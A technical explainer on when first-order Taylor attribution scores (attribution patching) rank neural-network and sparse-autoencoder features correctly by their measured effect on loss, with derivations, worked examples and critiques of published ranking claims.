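# When first-order Taylor attributions rank features correctly by their effect on loss, and when they do not

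## What the score is and what it is meant to predict

First-order attribution estimates how much each internal part of a neural network matters to the network's output. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through its internal computations. A researcher picks an output of interest, uses calculus to give every internal part a score, and inspects the parts with the largest scores. Each score is a quick estimate of something the researcher could measure directly, one part at a time, but measuring every part this way usually takes too much computation. Hardly anyone inspects the parts with the lowest scores, so an important part can be missed if it is ranked too low.

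### Activations, features and loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In between, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer revises. These numbers are the model's activations. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

A feature, in what follows, is any internal unit that a researcher can change separately. It may be a neuron, or the output of an attention head, which is a component that moves information between token positions. It may also be a direction in the space of activations. Directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

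x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, the v's are the learned directions, and each f is a strength that is never negative and is zero on most inputs. The vector b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. SAEs are attractive because people can often make sense of the directions, which crowdworkers in the same study rated significantly more interpretable than neurons. The drawback is that there are a great many directions.

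The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text. For one token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is a slope, the rate at which the loss rises as that activation increases by a tiny amount and the later layers respond. A single backward pass, the procedure used in training, computes the slopes for all activations.

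### From the effect to the score

Take one feature whose value in the original run is x. An intervention overwrites it with x + δ, and δ is the change. Write L(x) for the loss as a function of this one value, with the input fixed and everything downstream recomputed. The effect of the intervention is

Δ = L(x + δ) − L(x)

A positive effect means that the intervention raises the loss, so the feature was helping the model produce the text, and a negative effect means that the feature was hindering it. Papers use different sign conventions, often because some measure success instead of loss, so comparing two lists requires checking the convention each one uses.

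Measuring Δ directly is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. A researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. While running it on "The Colosseum is in", the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value and measures how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. An intervention that removes a feature, by setting it to zero, to its mean or to its value on another input, is called an ablation.

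The score comes from the Taylor expansion of L around the original value:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + L′(x)δ + ½L″(x)δ² + …

Subtracting L(x) from both sides and keeping only the first remaining term on the right gives the score, s = L′(x)δ, the gradient times the change. If the feature is a vector, such as an attention head's output, the product is a dot product. The rest is the remainder, r = Δ − s. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also treats the measured effect as the reference and the remainder as the error to explain.

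The exact effect Δ equals δ times the average slope of the loss between x and x + δ. The score uses the slope at x instead of that average. It is therefore exact when the loss is linear over the interval, and otherwise its accuracy depends on how close the slope at x is to the average.

### OpenAI's latent attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in the OpenAI study *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used the score to look for the SAE features (they call them latents) that cause a model to misbehave. One of their models had learned through fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information, and the misbehaviour had spread well beyond health. They sampled 35 pairs of completions from this model. Each pair came from a single prompt and contained one aligned and one misaligned completion.

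Their intervention is mean ablation of a direction. Let a be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, dᵢ the direction of feature i, and ā the average activation over a large collection of prompts. The projection a·dᵢ measures the activation along that direction. The intervention replaces it with ā·dᵢ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The effect is the resulting rise in the loss on the completion. They acknowledge that this simplifies what an SAE does, because it skips the encoder. Learned directions can overlap, so a projection onto one of them can also include contributions from neighbouring features.

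The change is (ā − a)·dᵢ. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to a, the slope along the direction is g·dᵢ. Multiplying the two gives

s = (g·dᵢ)((ā − a)·dᵢ) = −(g·dᵢ)((a − ā)·dᵢ)

The OpenAI post uses the right-hand form, but there δ denotes the score itself. Suppose the projection is 4, its average is 1 and the slope is −0.02. The change is then −3 and the score is 0.06. Ablating the feature at that token should raise the loss by about 0.06, which would cut the completion's probability by about 6%.

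Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these scores over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the feature's score for the aligned completion from its score for the misaligned one, and average again over pairs. They keep the 100 features with the largest result. (They then tested those features by steering, which adds a direction to the activations and so is a different intervention from the one that the score estimates.)

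They also say the approximation is decent only if the gradient is "mostly constant" between the original projection and its average. Their counterexample is a gradient taken on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is nearly flat at both ends. For such cases they suggest refinements such as integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points along the change. This condition concerns the accuracy of each score, but selecting a top 100 doesn't require accurate scores, because they can all be wrong and still be in the right order. For example, the ranking would be perfect if every score were exactly half the effect.

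The score multiplies a feature's gradient by the change that ablation makes to the feature, so it can rank features differently from the gradient alone. If a feature has a slope of −5 but sits exactly at its average value, mean ablation does nothing to it. Its effect and its score are both zero, even though moving the feature would change the loss a great deal. A feature with a slope of only −0.2 that sits 3 units above its average scores 0.6. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that the gradient finds features that could cause a completion, while attribution finds features that did, because they were also active. The product is also preferable because it doesn't depend on the feature's units. With units ten times smaller, the gradient shrinks tenfold and the change grows tenfold, so their product stays the same.

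### Why anyone approximates

OpenAI's team typically uses an SAE with about two million latents. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every feature, at every token position, for every completion. A 100-token prompt would therefore require 200 million forward passes for a single completion, and 14 billion for the 70 completions in the experiment. Patching every neuron in a large model poses the same problem. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

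Attribution patching computes the scores of all features together. Nanda introduced the technique under that name in 2023 in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of an incomplete project from a period at the AI company Anthropic. The expansion is older, and Kramár and colleagues credit papers from 2016 and 2017 with suggesting it. Nanda's method compares two prompts that differ in one detail. It runs a forward pass on each prompt to get the changes and one backward pass to get the gradients. Each score then takes only a multiplication and a sum. Mean ablation with a stored average does not need the second prompt. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimated that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster, since it replaces 120,000 forward passes with the equivalent of four.

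The argument for the technique was that a well-chosen patch is a small, local change, and linear approximations work well for small changes. Nanda suggested using the scores to pick the top N features and then patching those properly, not using the scores in place of measurement. Underestimating a feature is then a worse error than overestimating it, because a feature wrongly left out of the top N is never checked, while one wrongly included wastes only one forward pass.

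### Which ranking?

"The most important features" can mean several things, and the literature slides between them.

Ranking features by signed effect puts those whose removal hurts the prediction most at the top. Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank this way, taking the largest positive scores. Ranking by absolute effect also gives a high place to features whose removal strongly helps the prediction. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its effect, and Marks and colleagues keep every feature whose absolute score passes a threshold. The choice matters because some features have strongly negative effects. GPT-2 Small, for instance, contains attention heads called negative name movers, which make the correct name less likely when the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". These heads rank at the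 very bottom by signed effect and near the top by absolute effect.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that earlier work conflated the two goals, so their interpretability benchmark, *MIB*, uses separate metrics for each. They note that some studies select components by one goal and evaluate the selection by the other.

We can also judge the score by whether it puts the right features in the top k. A researcher who plans to inspect 100 features cares whether the right 100 are on the list, and not much about whether the 40th and 41st are swapped. The top k can come from either the signed or the absolute ranking.

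### Measuring agreement

Two numbers describe how well the order by score matches the order by effect. Take five invented features:

| Feature | Effect Δ | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| E | −0.40 | −0.15 |

Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs that both columns put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, with values near 0 for unrelated rankings. Five features make ten pairs. By signed value, the effects rank A, B, C, D, E and the scores rank A, C, D, B, E. The columns disagree on B against C and on B against D, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If importance means absolute value instead, the effects for the same features rank A, E, B, C, D and the scores rank A, C, E, D, B. The columns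 then disagree on three pairs, so tau falls to (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k features with the largest effects that are also among the k with the largest scores. With signed values and k = 2, A and B have the largest effects and A and C have the largest scores, so the overlap is one half. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report a measure of this kind, the recall of the ten largest effects, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*.

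Tau and top-k overlap can disagree sharply. Swapping only the best two of five features leaves tau at 0.8 but reduces the top-1 overlap to zero. Reversing only the bottom three lowers tau to 0.4 but leaves the top-2 overlap perfect. With two million features, most of them with effects near zero, nearly all pairs are pairs of unimportant features, so tau mostly reflects how those features are ordered. Overlap has to be compared with its chance level, which is k divided by the number of features. An overlap of one half is barely better than the 0.4 expected from guessing when k is 2 out of 5, but it is far better than the 0.00005 expected when k is 100 out of two million.

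### The intervention is part of the question

Both the effect and the score depend on what the researcher puts in the feature's place. Zero ablation sets δ = −x, mean ablation sets δ to the mean minus x, and patching from another input sets δ to the other input's value minus x. Suppose a feature equals 3 on every input and has a slope of −0.1. Under zero ablation its score is 0.3. Under mean ablation or patching, δ is zero, so the score and the effect are also zero.

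The choice of replacement value also changes the ranking of components in a real language model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured the effects of ablating attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers) in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task, without using gradients. They compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from counterfactual inputs, in which random names replace the originals. The rank correlation was 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual objection to zero ablation, that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no reason to treat it as a neutral state for a component.

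Scores for one intervention can disagree with the measured effects of another even when the Taylor approximation is accurate. Mueller and colleagues used attribution patching to score connections between components, once with replacement values from a counterfactual input and once with mean values, and evaluated both sets of scores with counterfactual interventions. On GPT-2 Small's name task, the distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 for the counterfactual scores and 0.29 for the mean-ablation scores, where 0 is best. They had expected this gap because only the counterfactual scores matched the intervention used for evaluation. But a mismatch does not explain every poor result. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used zero ablation for both training and evaluation, and gradient-based methods that did well with counterfactual patching still did not come close to the same performance.

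### So is the output measure

Many studies differentiate something other than the loss, commonly the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw outputs for a correct and an incorrect token. A feature that raises both outputs equally doesn't change the logit difference, but it can change the loss on the correct token. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched between matched prompts to look for the two known negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. They found both using the logit difference but only one using probability.

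Even two measures of the same token can rank features differently. Suppose the invented features from earlier all affect one token, to which the model gives probability 0.5. Removing A raises the loss by 0.50, which lowers the probability to 0.30. Removing E lowers the loss by 0.40, which raises the probability to 0.75. A therefore has the larger absolute effect on loss, but E has the larger absolute effect on probability (0.25 against 0.20). The scores, ranked by absolute value, put the features in the same order for both measures, with A above E, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the loss times −p, and that factor is the same for every feature.

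## When a larger score guarantees a larger effect

Ranking features by score makes sense only if a feature with a larger score also has a larger effect. *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) uses this assumption to define faithfulness. An attribution method is faithful if, whenever feature i scores at least as high as feature j, deleting i changes the output at least as much as deleting j. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) extends the idea to groups of sources, where removing a group with a higher total score should have a larger effect on the probability of the model's answer. It tests this with a rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

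For Taylor scores the assumption is false in general. A few lines of algebra show when it is true.

### The condition for two features

Let features i and j have scores sᵢ > sⱼ. Each effect is a score plus a remainder, so

Δᵢ − Δⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ) − (rⱼ − rᵢ)

Feature i therefore has the larger signed effect exactly when

sᵢ − sⱼ > rⱼ − rᵢ

Only the difference between the remainders matters for the ranking. Suppose the scores are 0.30 and 0.20. If both remainders are 5, the effects are 5.30 and 5.20, so the scores are poor estimates but their order is right. If the remainders are −0.06 and +0.06, the scores are much better estimates, but the effects are 0.24 and 0.26, so the order is wrong.

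A researcher who has computed only the scores doesn't know the remainders, but may know a limit on their size. Since rⱼ − rᵢ can't exceed |rᵢ| + |rⱼ|, the order is certain to be right when

sᵢ − sⱼ > |rᵢ| + |rⱼ|

No weaker condition on the sizes alone would guarantee the order, because in the worst case the gap between the two effects is smaller than the gap between the scores by |rᵢ| + |rⱼ|. The same condition with |sᵢ| − |sⱼ| on the left guarantees the order by absolute effect, since |Δᵢ| is at least |sᵢ| − |rᵢ| and |Δⱼ| is at most |sⱼ| + |rⱼ|.

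This inequality also appears in other fields that rank things using imperfect estimates. *HoloCosm* (2026) derives it for AI models whose benchmark results come from a subset of the questions. *MCIR* (2026) has a version for another measure of feature importance, in which two features can swap only if their true gap is at most twice the error bound. Both papers start from the true gap. Someone with only a list of scores has to start from the gap between scores, but the same algebra works in that direction. As *HoloCosm* notes, a small average error does not ensure that the condition holds for any particular close pair, and this applies here too. Across two million features, the average remainder can be 0.001 even if every feature in the top 100 has a remainder of 0.1.

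### Limits on the remainder

One way to limit the remainder is to limit how fast the slope can change. Suppose the gradient changes by at most K for each unit that the feature moves. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Mode Matters*, a paper on designing drug molecules, give the standard derivation. After a fraction t of the change, the feature has moved a distance t‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change (its absolute value, if the feature is a single number). The gradient there differs from the original gradient by at most Kt‖δ‖. The error therefore builds up at a rate of at most Kt‖δ‖², and integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

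|r| ≤ ½K‖δ‖²

Putting this into the pairwise condition, the order is safe when

sᵢ − sⱼ > ½K(‖δᵢ‖² + ‖δⱼ‖²)

With K = 0.02 and changes of length 3 and 1, for instance, the scores must differ by more than 0.1. If both changes were twice as long, the scores would double, but the required gap would quadruple. This is a problem in practice because features often rank highly due to large changes, which have the loosest limits on their remainders.

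If the loss is linear, K is zero and any two unequal scores are in the right order. The choice of attribution method also hardly matters. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that for a linear model, every method that satisfies three common axioms gives the gradient times the change, up to a sign convention. The axioms are that the attributions add up to the total change in output, that a feature that never affects the output gets zero, and that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions.

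For a real network, K is hard to obtain. A single K for every input and feature would have to cover the greatest curvature anywhere, which would probably make the required gap too large to be useful. But K only has to hold between the original and changed values of the two features being compared. Zhang and Wang similarly limit their smoothness assumption to the segment that the patch crosses.

A limit on the relative error is easier to work with. Suppose both scores are positive and each remainder is at most a fraction ρ of its score, with ρ below 1. Then Δᵢ is at least (1 − ρ)sᵢ and Δⱼ is at most (1 + ρ)sⱼ, so the order is safe when

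sᵢ / sⱼ > (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

The required ratio is 1.22 for ρ = 0.1, 1.86 for ρ = 0.3 and 3 for ρ = 0.5. The same rule applies to the absolute values of the scores when features are ranked by absolute effect. If ρ is below 1, every effect also has the same sign as its score, so any feature with a positive score has a larger signed effect than any feature with a negative one.

Zhang and Wang's reliability score gives an estimate of ρ without measuring the effect. It is the size of the second-order Taylor term divided by the size of the score:

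R = |½δᵀHδ| / |s|

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The ratio |r|/|s| is provably at most (1 + α)R, where α bounds the combined size of all terms beyond second order, as a fraction of the second-order term. So (1 + α)R can serve as ρ. When ρ reaches 1, no ratio between two scores, however large, guarantees that the feature with the larger score has the larger effect. One attention head in GPT-2 Small had a reliability score of 1.32, and it ranked 27th by attribution score but 7th by effect.

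Zhang and Wang correct the features whose reliability score is above 0.1 in some experiments and above 0.3 in others. These cut-offs are sensible for deciding whether to trust a single attribution score, but they don't guarantee that two features are ranked correctly. Even if α is zero, two features with reliability scores just under 0.3 can be in the wrong order unless one's attribution score is at least 1.86 times the other's. At ρ = 0.1, attribution scores of 1.00 and 0.95 are compatible with effects of 0.92 and 1.00.

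Close scores are unavoidable when there are many features. At most 12 features can have scores between 0.1 and 1 if each score is at least 1.22 times the next lower one, and at most 4 can if the ratio is at least 1.86. With a limit on relative error, we can therefore sort thousands of features into broad bands, but we can't guarantee that the whole ranking is correct.

### From pairs to the top k

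A researcher who wants the right 100 features only needs the condition to hold across the cut-off. Let T be the set of k features with the highest scores. T is also the top k by signed effect if the lowest possible effect inside T is above the highest possible effect outside it:

min over T of (sᵢ − |rᵢ|) > max outside T of (sⱼ + |rⱼ|)

If no remainder is larger than ε, T contains the k features with the largest effects whenever the kth and (k + 1)th highest scores differ by more than 2ε. If the remainders instead have a relative limit ρ and those two scores are positive, the ratio of the kth to the (k + 1)th must exceed (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The order within T may still be wrong. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) gives a statistical counterpart for a different kind of attribution. The estimated top k by absolute value matches the true top k with probability tending to one if the error is negligible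 compared with the gap at the cut-off.

That gap will usually be tiny, since there is no reason for the 100th score in a list of two million features to be noticeably higher than the 101st. The bound still rules out most of the list. At least k features have effects of s₍ₖ₎ − ε or more, where s₍ₖ₎ is the kth highest score. A feature that scores below s₍ₖ₎ − 2ε has an effect below s₍ₖ₎ − ε, so it can't be in the true top k. If the error bound is relative, with ρ = 0.3, a researcher can discard every feature that scores below 54% of the kth score. Measuring the effects of the remaining features will then find the true top k. Under this bound, Nanda's proposal to score everything and patch only the top N works if N is large enough to include every feature that scores at least 54% of the kth score.

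Even a wrong list may have a total effect close to that of the correct one. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the related problem of choosing which features to measure. If each score is within ε of its target, taking the B highest scores loses at most 2Bε in total. The same argument applies to effects. A feature that wrongly enters the top k has an effect at most 2ε below that of the feature it displaced, so for k = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chosen features' effects add up to at most 0.2 less than those of the true top 100. This bound is reassuring for someone who wants features with large effects, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular feature belongs on the list.

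### A reversal

Take two new features, A and B, and suppose that a researcher can make any fraction t of the full change, from the original run at t = 0 to complete ablation at t = 1. The effects are

A: t − 0.6t²

B: 0.5t + 0.3t²

The scores are the linear parts, t and 0.5t, so A scores twice as high as B whatever the fraction.

| Fraction t | Score of A | Score of B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
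|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.384 | 0.408 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.800 |

A's effect levels off as the change grows, while B's accelerates. This curvature comes mostly from the layers after the feature. The two effects are equal when 0.5t = 0.9t², at t ≈ 0.56, and the ranking is right only below that fraction. At full ablation, B has twice the effect of A.

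The pairwise guarantee gives the same switching point. The remainders are −0.6t² and +0.3t², so the guarantee requires 0.5t > 0.6t² + 0.3t². This condition is exact here because the remainders have opposite signs, which is the worst case. The version with a single curvature limit K is more conservative. The second derivatives are −1.2 and 0.6, so K has to be 1.2 to cover both features, and the guarantee holds only up to about t = 0.42, although the order is still correct at that point.

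The example shows something general about small changes. When both changes shrink by a factor t, the gap between the scores shrinks in proportion to t, but the limits on the remainders shrink in proportion to t². With sᵢ, sⱼ and the changes taken at full size, the order is safe for every

t < 2(sᵢ − sⱼ) / (K(‖δᵢ‖² + ‖δⱼ‖²))

The right-hand side is positive whenever the scores differ, so they rank the two features correctly for small enough changes. How small the changes must be depends on the pair. If A's score at full ablation were 0.501 instead of 1 and the curvatures stayed the same, the order would switch at about t = 0.001.

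Researchers can't make an ablation ranking reliable by shrinking the changes, because ablation fixes t at 1. A ranking based on smaller changes describes the effect of changing each feature slightly, not of ablating it.

When two features have equal scores, the scores can't rank them even for tiny changes, because the remainders alone determine the order. Every score is equal in one common case, when a study measures an ablation's effect by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence is zero in the original run and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero for every feature. As *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) points out, attribution patching therefore estimates an effect of exactly zero, whatever the true effect is. For this reason, the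 study ablated 100 SAE features one at a time and measured the divergence directly.

### Errors that leave the order intact

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists low approximation error among three principles for a good attribution. Low error is neither sufficient for a correct ranking, as the close pairs show, nor necessary, because some errors can be arbitrarily large without changing any feature's rank.

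If every effect equals its score plus the same constant, the signed order is correct. Zhang and colleagues found something close to this on individual prompts, where the remainders of many neurons share a sign. Adding one common number to all the unmeasured estimates reduced average error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on more measurements. This addition can't change the signed order of these estimates, but it can change their absolute order. With scores of 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of 0.2, the effects are 0.5 and −0.2, so the feature with the smaller absolute score has the larger absolute effect.

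A shared positive factor preserves both orders, and the factor can vary a little between features. If every effect lies between m and M times its score, with m above zero, two positive scores are in the right order whenever the ratio of the larger to the smaller exceeds M/m. The earlier rule is the special case in which m is 1 − ρ and M is 1 + ρ. It can require a much larger ratio than necessary because it uses only the maximum size of the relative error, while the order depends on how much that error varies between features. Suppose every effect is between 0.4 and 0.5 times its score. The remainders can then be as large as 60% of the scores, so the earlier rule requires a ratio of 4, but any ratio above 1.25 is enough.

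Scores rank features correctly if the effect is an increasing function of the score. When the estimates are also noisy, a bias that grows with the effect can improve the ranking, because it moves the estimates further apart and the noise swaps them less often. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) shows this for estimates of how people respond to an intervention such as an advertisement.

A network can produce such a relation exactly. Suppose each change adds some amount u to a single quantity z, and the loss is an increasing function φ of z. The score is φ′(z)u and the effect is φ(z + u) − φ(z). If the slope φ′(z) is not zero in the original run, both increase with u, so they rank the features in the same order, however sharply φ bends. If a model chose between only two tokens, its loss would be log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the raw output for the wrong token minus the raw output for the right one.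 Features that add to z linearly would then always be in the right signed order. With a full vocabulary, the loss depends on many raw outputs, and this guarantee no longer applies. The A and B example could not arise from a single z, because effects that pass through one increasing function never change order as t grows.

Even in this favourable case, the ranking by absolute score can be wrong. Suppose the loss is eᶻ, with z = 0 in the original run, and one feature adds 1 to z while another subtracts 1.1. The slope at z = 0 is 1, so the scores are +1 and −1.1. The effects are e − 1 ≈ 1.72 and e⁻¹·¹ − 1 ≈ −0.67. The signed order is right, but the second feature has the larger absolute score and a much smaller absolute effect. This happens because eᶻ gets steeper as z increases, which makes positive effects larger than their scores and negative effects smaller in absolute value. Among features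 whose scores have the same sign, the absolute order is still correct.

### Published claims about ranking

Some published ranking claims are less strict than these conditions require. The clearest case is a corollary by Chen and colleagues, who train a network that assigns an energy to a molecule. They measure a fragment's importance by masking its features and recording the change in energy. They also rank fragments by the summed lengths of the gradients at each fragment's atoms, which takes less computation. In the corollary, they call this ranking "asymptotically equivalent" to the ranking by absolute effect if each gradient is aligned with the atom's feature vector. To prove this, they assume that the remainder is small relative to the first-order term, replace the effect with that term, and conclude that the two quantities induce "the same ordering of fragments".

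The conclusion doesn't follow, because with a remainder of 10%, any two fragments whose scores are within a factor of 1.22 can still swap ranks. In the alignment step, the proof also assumes that if a gradient g points the same way as a feature vector x, their product is proportional to ‖g‖. The product is ‖g‖‖x‖, so this holds only if ‖x‖ is the same for every atom. For example, an atom with ‖g‖ = 2 and ‖x‖ = 1 has a product of 2, and an atom with ‖g‖ = 1 and ‖x‖ = 3 has a product of 3, so ranking them by gradient length puts them in the wrong order.

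The word "asymptotically" could make part of the claim correct, because unequal scores correctly order sufficiently small changes. But masking removes a fragment entirely, so the change is not small. The flaw matters less for their system than for the theory, because they score fragments by the exact change in energy and offer gradients only as a preliminary filter, which can tolerate some misordering.

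*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) comes closer to the right condition. It ranks documents by how strongly each one supports a language model's answer. The underlying intervention replaces the model's activation h at each answer token with (1 − α)h + αv, where v is the document's average activation and α is small. To first order, the gain in the answer's log-probability is αg·v, where g is the summed gradient, minus a term that is the same for every document. The ranking score correctly omits that term, since it doesn't affect the order. According to the paper, the approximation is accurate when α is small enough that higher-order terms "do not dominate the ranking".

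This proviso at least concerns the ranking rather than the size of each estimate, but higher-order terms can reverse a close pair without dominating. Two documents with first-order gains of 0.050 and 0.049 swap places if their remainders are −0.001 and +0.001, about 2% of the gains. α therefore has to be small relative to the gap between the closest documents whose order matters. A later shortcut is riskier. To avoid the backward pass, Li and colleagues replace the gradient for each answer token with the model's output vector for that token, which omits a probability-weighted average of the output vectors for all tokens. The omitted term differs between documents, so leaving it out can change their order. They acknowledge that the omission can matter when the model is unsure of the next token.

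*DADP* (2026), a paper on pruning (deleting a network's connections to make it smaller), scores each connection by the absolute value of the activation entering it times the gradient at the neuron it feeds. The paper's theorem states that this metric equals the size of the first-order change in loss from setting the connection's weight to zero, per unit of weight. The theorem is true, but it concerns the first-order estimate rather than the actual change in loss. Dividing by the weight can also change the ranking, because weights differ between connections. If two connections have weights of 2 and 0.1 and metrics of 0.3 and 0.5, their predicted changes in loss are 0.6 and 0.05, so the metric ranks the second connection higher while the Taylor scores rank the first higher.

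Liu and colleagues define faithfulness as a requirement without claiming that Taylor scores meet it, and their own method uses a different kind of score. The requirement is very strict for Taylor scores. Because the definition uses "at least as large", two features with equal scores must have equal effects, so the all-zero scores for KL divergence would fail unless every ablation had the same effect. A single reversed pair among two million features also makes a method unfaithful, even if the two effects differ by a millionth. In practice, Liu and colleagues evaluate methods by deleting features in ranked order and measuring the area under the resulting curve, which is much less sensitive to swaps between features with nearly equal effects.

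There seems to be no published theorem on when first-order scores rank SAE features correctly by their effect on loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, gives the usual condition: the first-order formula is reliable when the change is small enough for higher-order terms to be negligible, and when changing the feature means something in the original activation space. For ranking, "negligible" has to mean small compared with the gap between two features' scores. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares first-order predictions with the measured effects of ablating single SAE features, and finds that gradient-based predictions have the right sign far more often than probe-based ones. Correct signs guarantee the right order only between features with positive scores and features with negative scores, not among the positive-scoring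 features that make up a top 100 by signed effect.

The nearest work, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026), concerns a different ordering. It studies SAEs that compute a number for every feature, keep the k largest positive ones and set the rest to zero. An intervention in one layer shifts these numbers in the next. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its number must move, with the others held fixed, before the selection changes. A feature therefore keeps its place if its margin exceeds the shift in its own number plus the largest shift in any competing feature's number. This is the pairwise condition applied to the SAE's choice of features instead of the loss. Predicting that choice correctly does not guarantee an accurate prediction of the model's output. On one pair of SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M, predicting the new selection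 cut the median error in the predicted feature strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change scores 1. But when Li wrote those strengths back into the model, they predicted the change in its output on a subject–verb agreement task less accurately than the strengths predicted without the new selection.

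## How curvature in the rest of the network reorders features

For small changes, most of the remainder usually comes from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion:

q = ½δᵀHδ

For a feature that is a single number, this is ½L″(x)δ². For a vector, Hδ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the activation moves along δ, and its dot product with δ is the rate at which the slope in that direction changes. The factor of ½ appears because the slope changes steadily over the step, so its average change is half its final change.

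The effect is roughly s + q. If sᵢ > sⱼ, the two features swap places when

qⱼ − qᵢ > sᵢ − sⱼ

Curvature therefore changes the order only when it differs between features.

H depends on everything between the feature and the loss: later attention heads and neurons, normalisation layers, and the softmax that produces the final probabilities. The softmax is simple enough to work out exactly, and its curvature alone can reverse a ranking.

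### The final softmax

A language model produces one raw output, or logit, per token. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. If z_c is the logit of the correct token, the loss is

L = −z_c + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Suppose an ablation changes each logit by uₖ. Let E[u] be the average of these changes, weighted by the model's original probabilities, and let Var[u] be their variance under the same weights. Then

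s = E[u] − u_c

q = ½Var[u]

Δ = log E[eᵘ] − u_c

The formula for q comes from the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) derives this Hessian as diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by u on both sides gives Σpₖuₖ² − (Σpₖuₖ)², which is the variance of u under p. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves s, q and Δ unchanged.

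The loss is convex in the logits because a variance is never negative, so its graph never lies below a tangent. A score based on the exact logit changes can therefore be too low, but never too high.

For example, a model with a three-token vocabulary might assign probability 0.8 to the correct token and 0.1 to each wrong token. Ablating feature F lowers the correct token's logit by 1. Ablating feature G raises one wrong token's logit by 3 and lowers the other's by 2.

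| Feature | Logit changes | s | q | s + q | Effect Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (−1, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| G | (0, 3, −2) | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.04 |

F has twice G's score but less than a third of G's effect on the loss. G's score is low because its two logit changes nearly cancel in the average, but their squares add up in the variance. Ablating G makes a wrong token the most likely, with a probability of 0.71, while ablating F leaves the correct token the most likely, at 0.60. Adding q to the scores restores the right order, although the sum still underestimates G's effect. The scores alone would rank the two features correctly only if both changes were less than about a sixth of their full size.

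Part of the softmax's curvature can't change the signed order of features. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026), a paper on training methods, rewrites the loss on one token as a function of a single margin. If p is now the probability of the correct token, we can take the margin to be m = log((1 − p)/p), the log-odds against that token. The loss is then log(1 + eᵐ), which always increases with m, so the curvature of this function preserves the signed order. F raises m by 1, exactly as the first-order estimate predicts. G raises m by 2.31, where the first-order estimate is 0.5. The reversal comes entirely from the shift in probability between the wrong tokens. The token that G boosts ends up with nearly all of their combined probability, but the first-order estimate still weights them equally.

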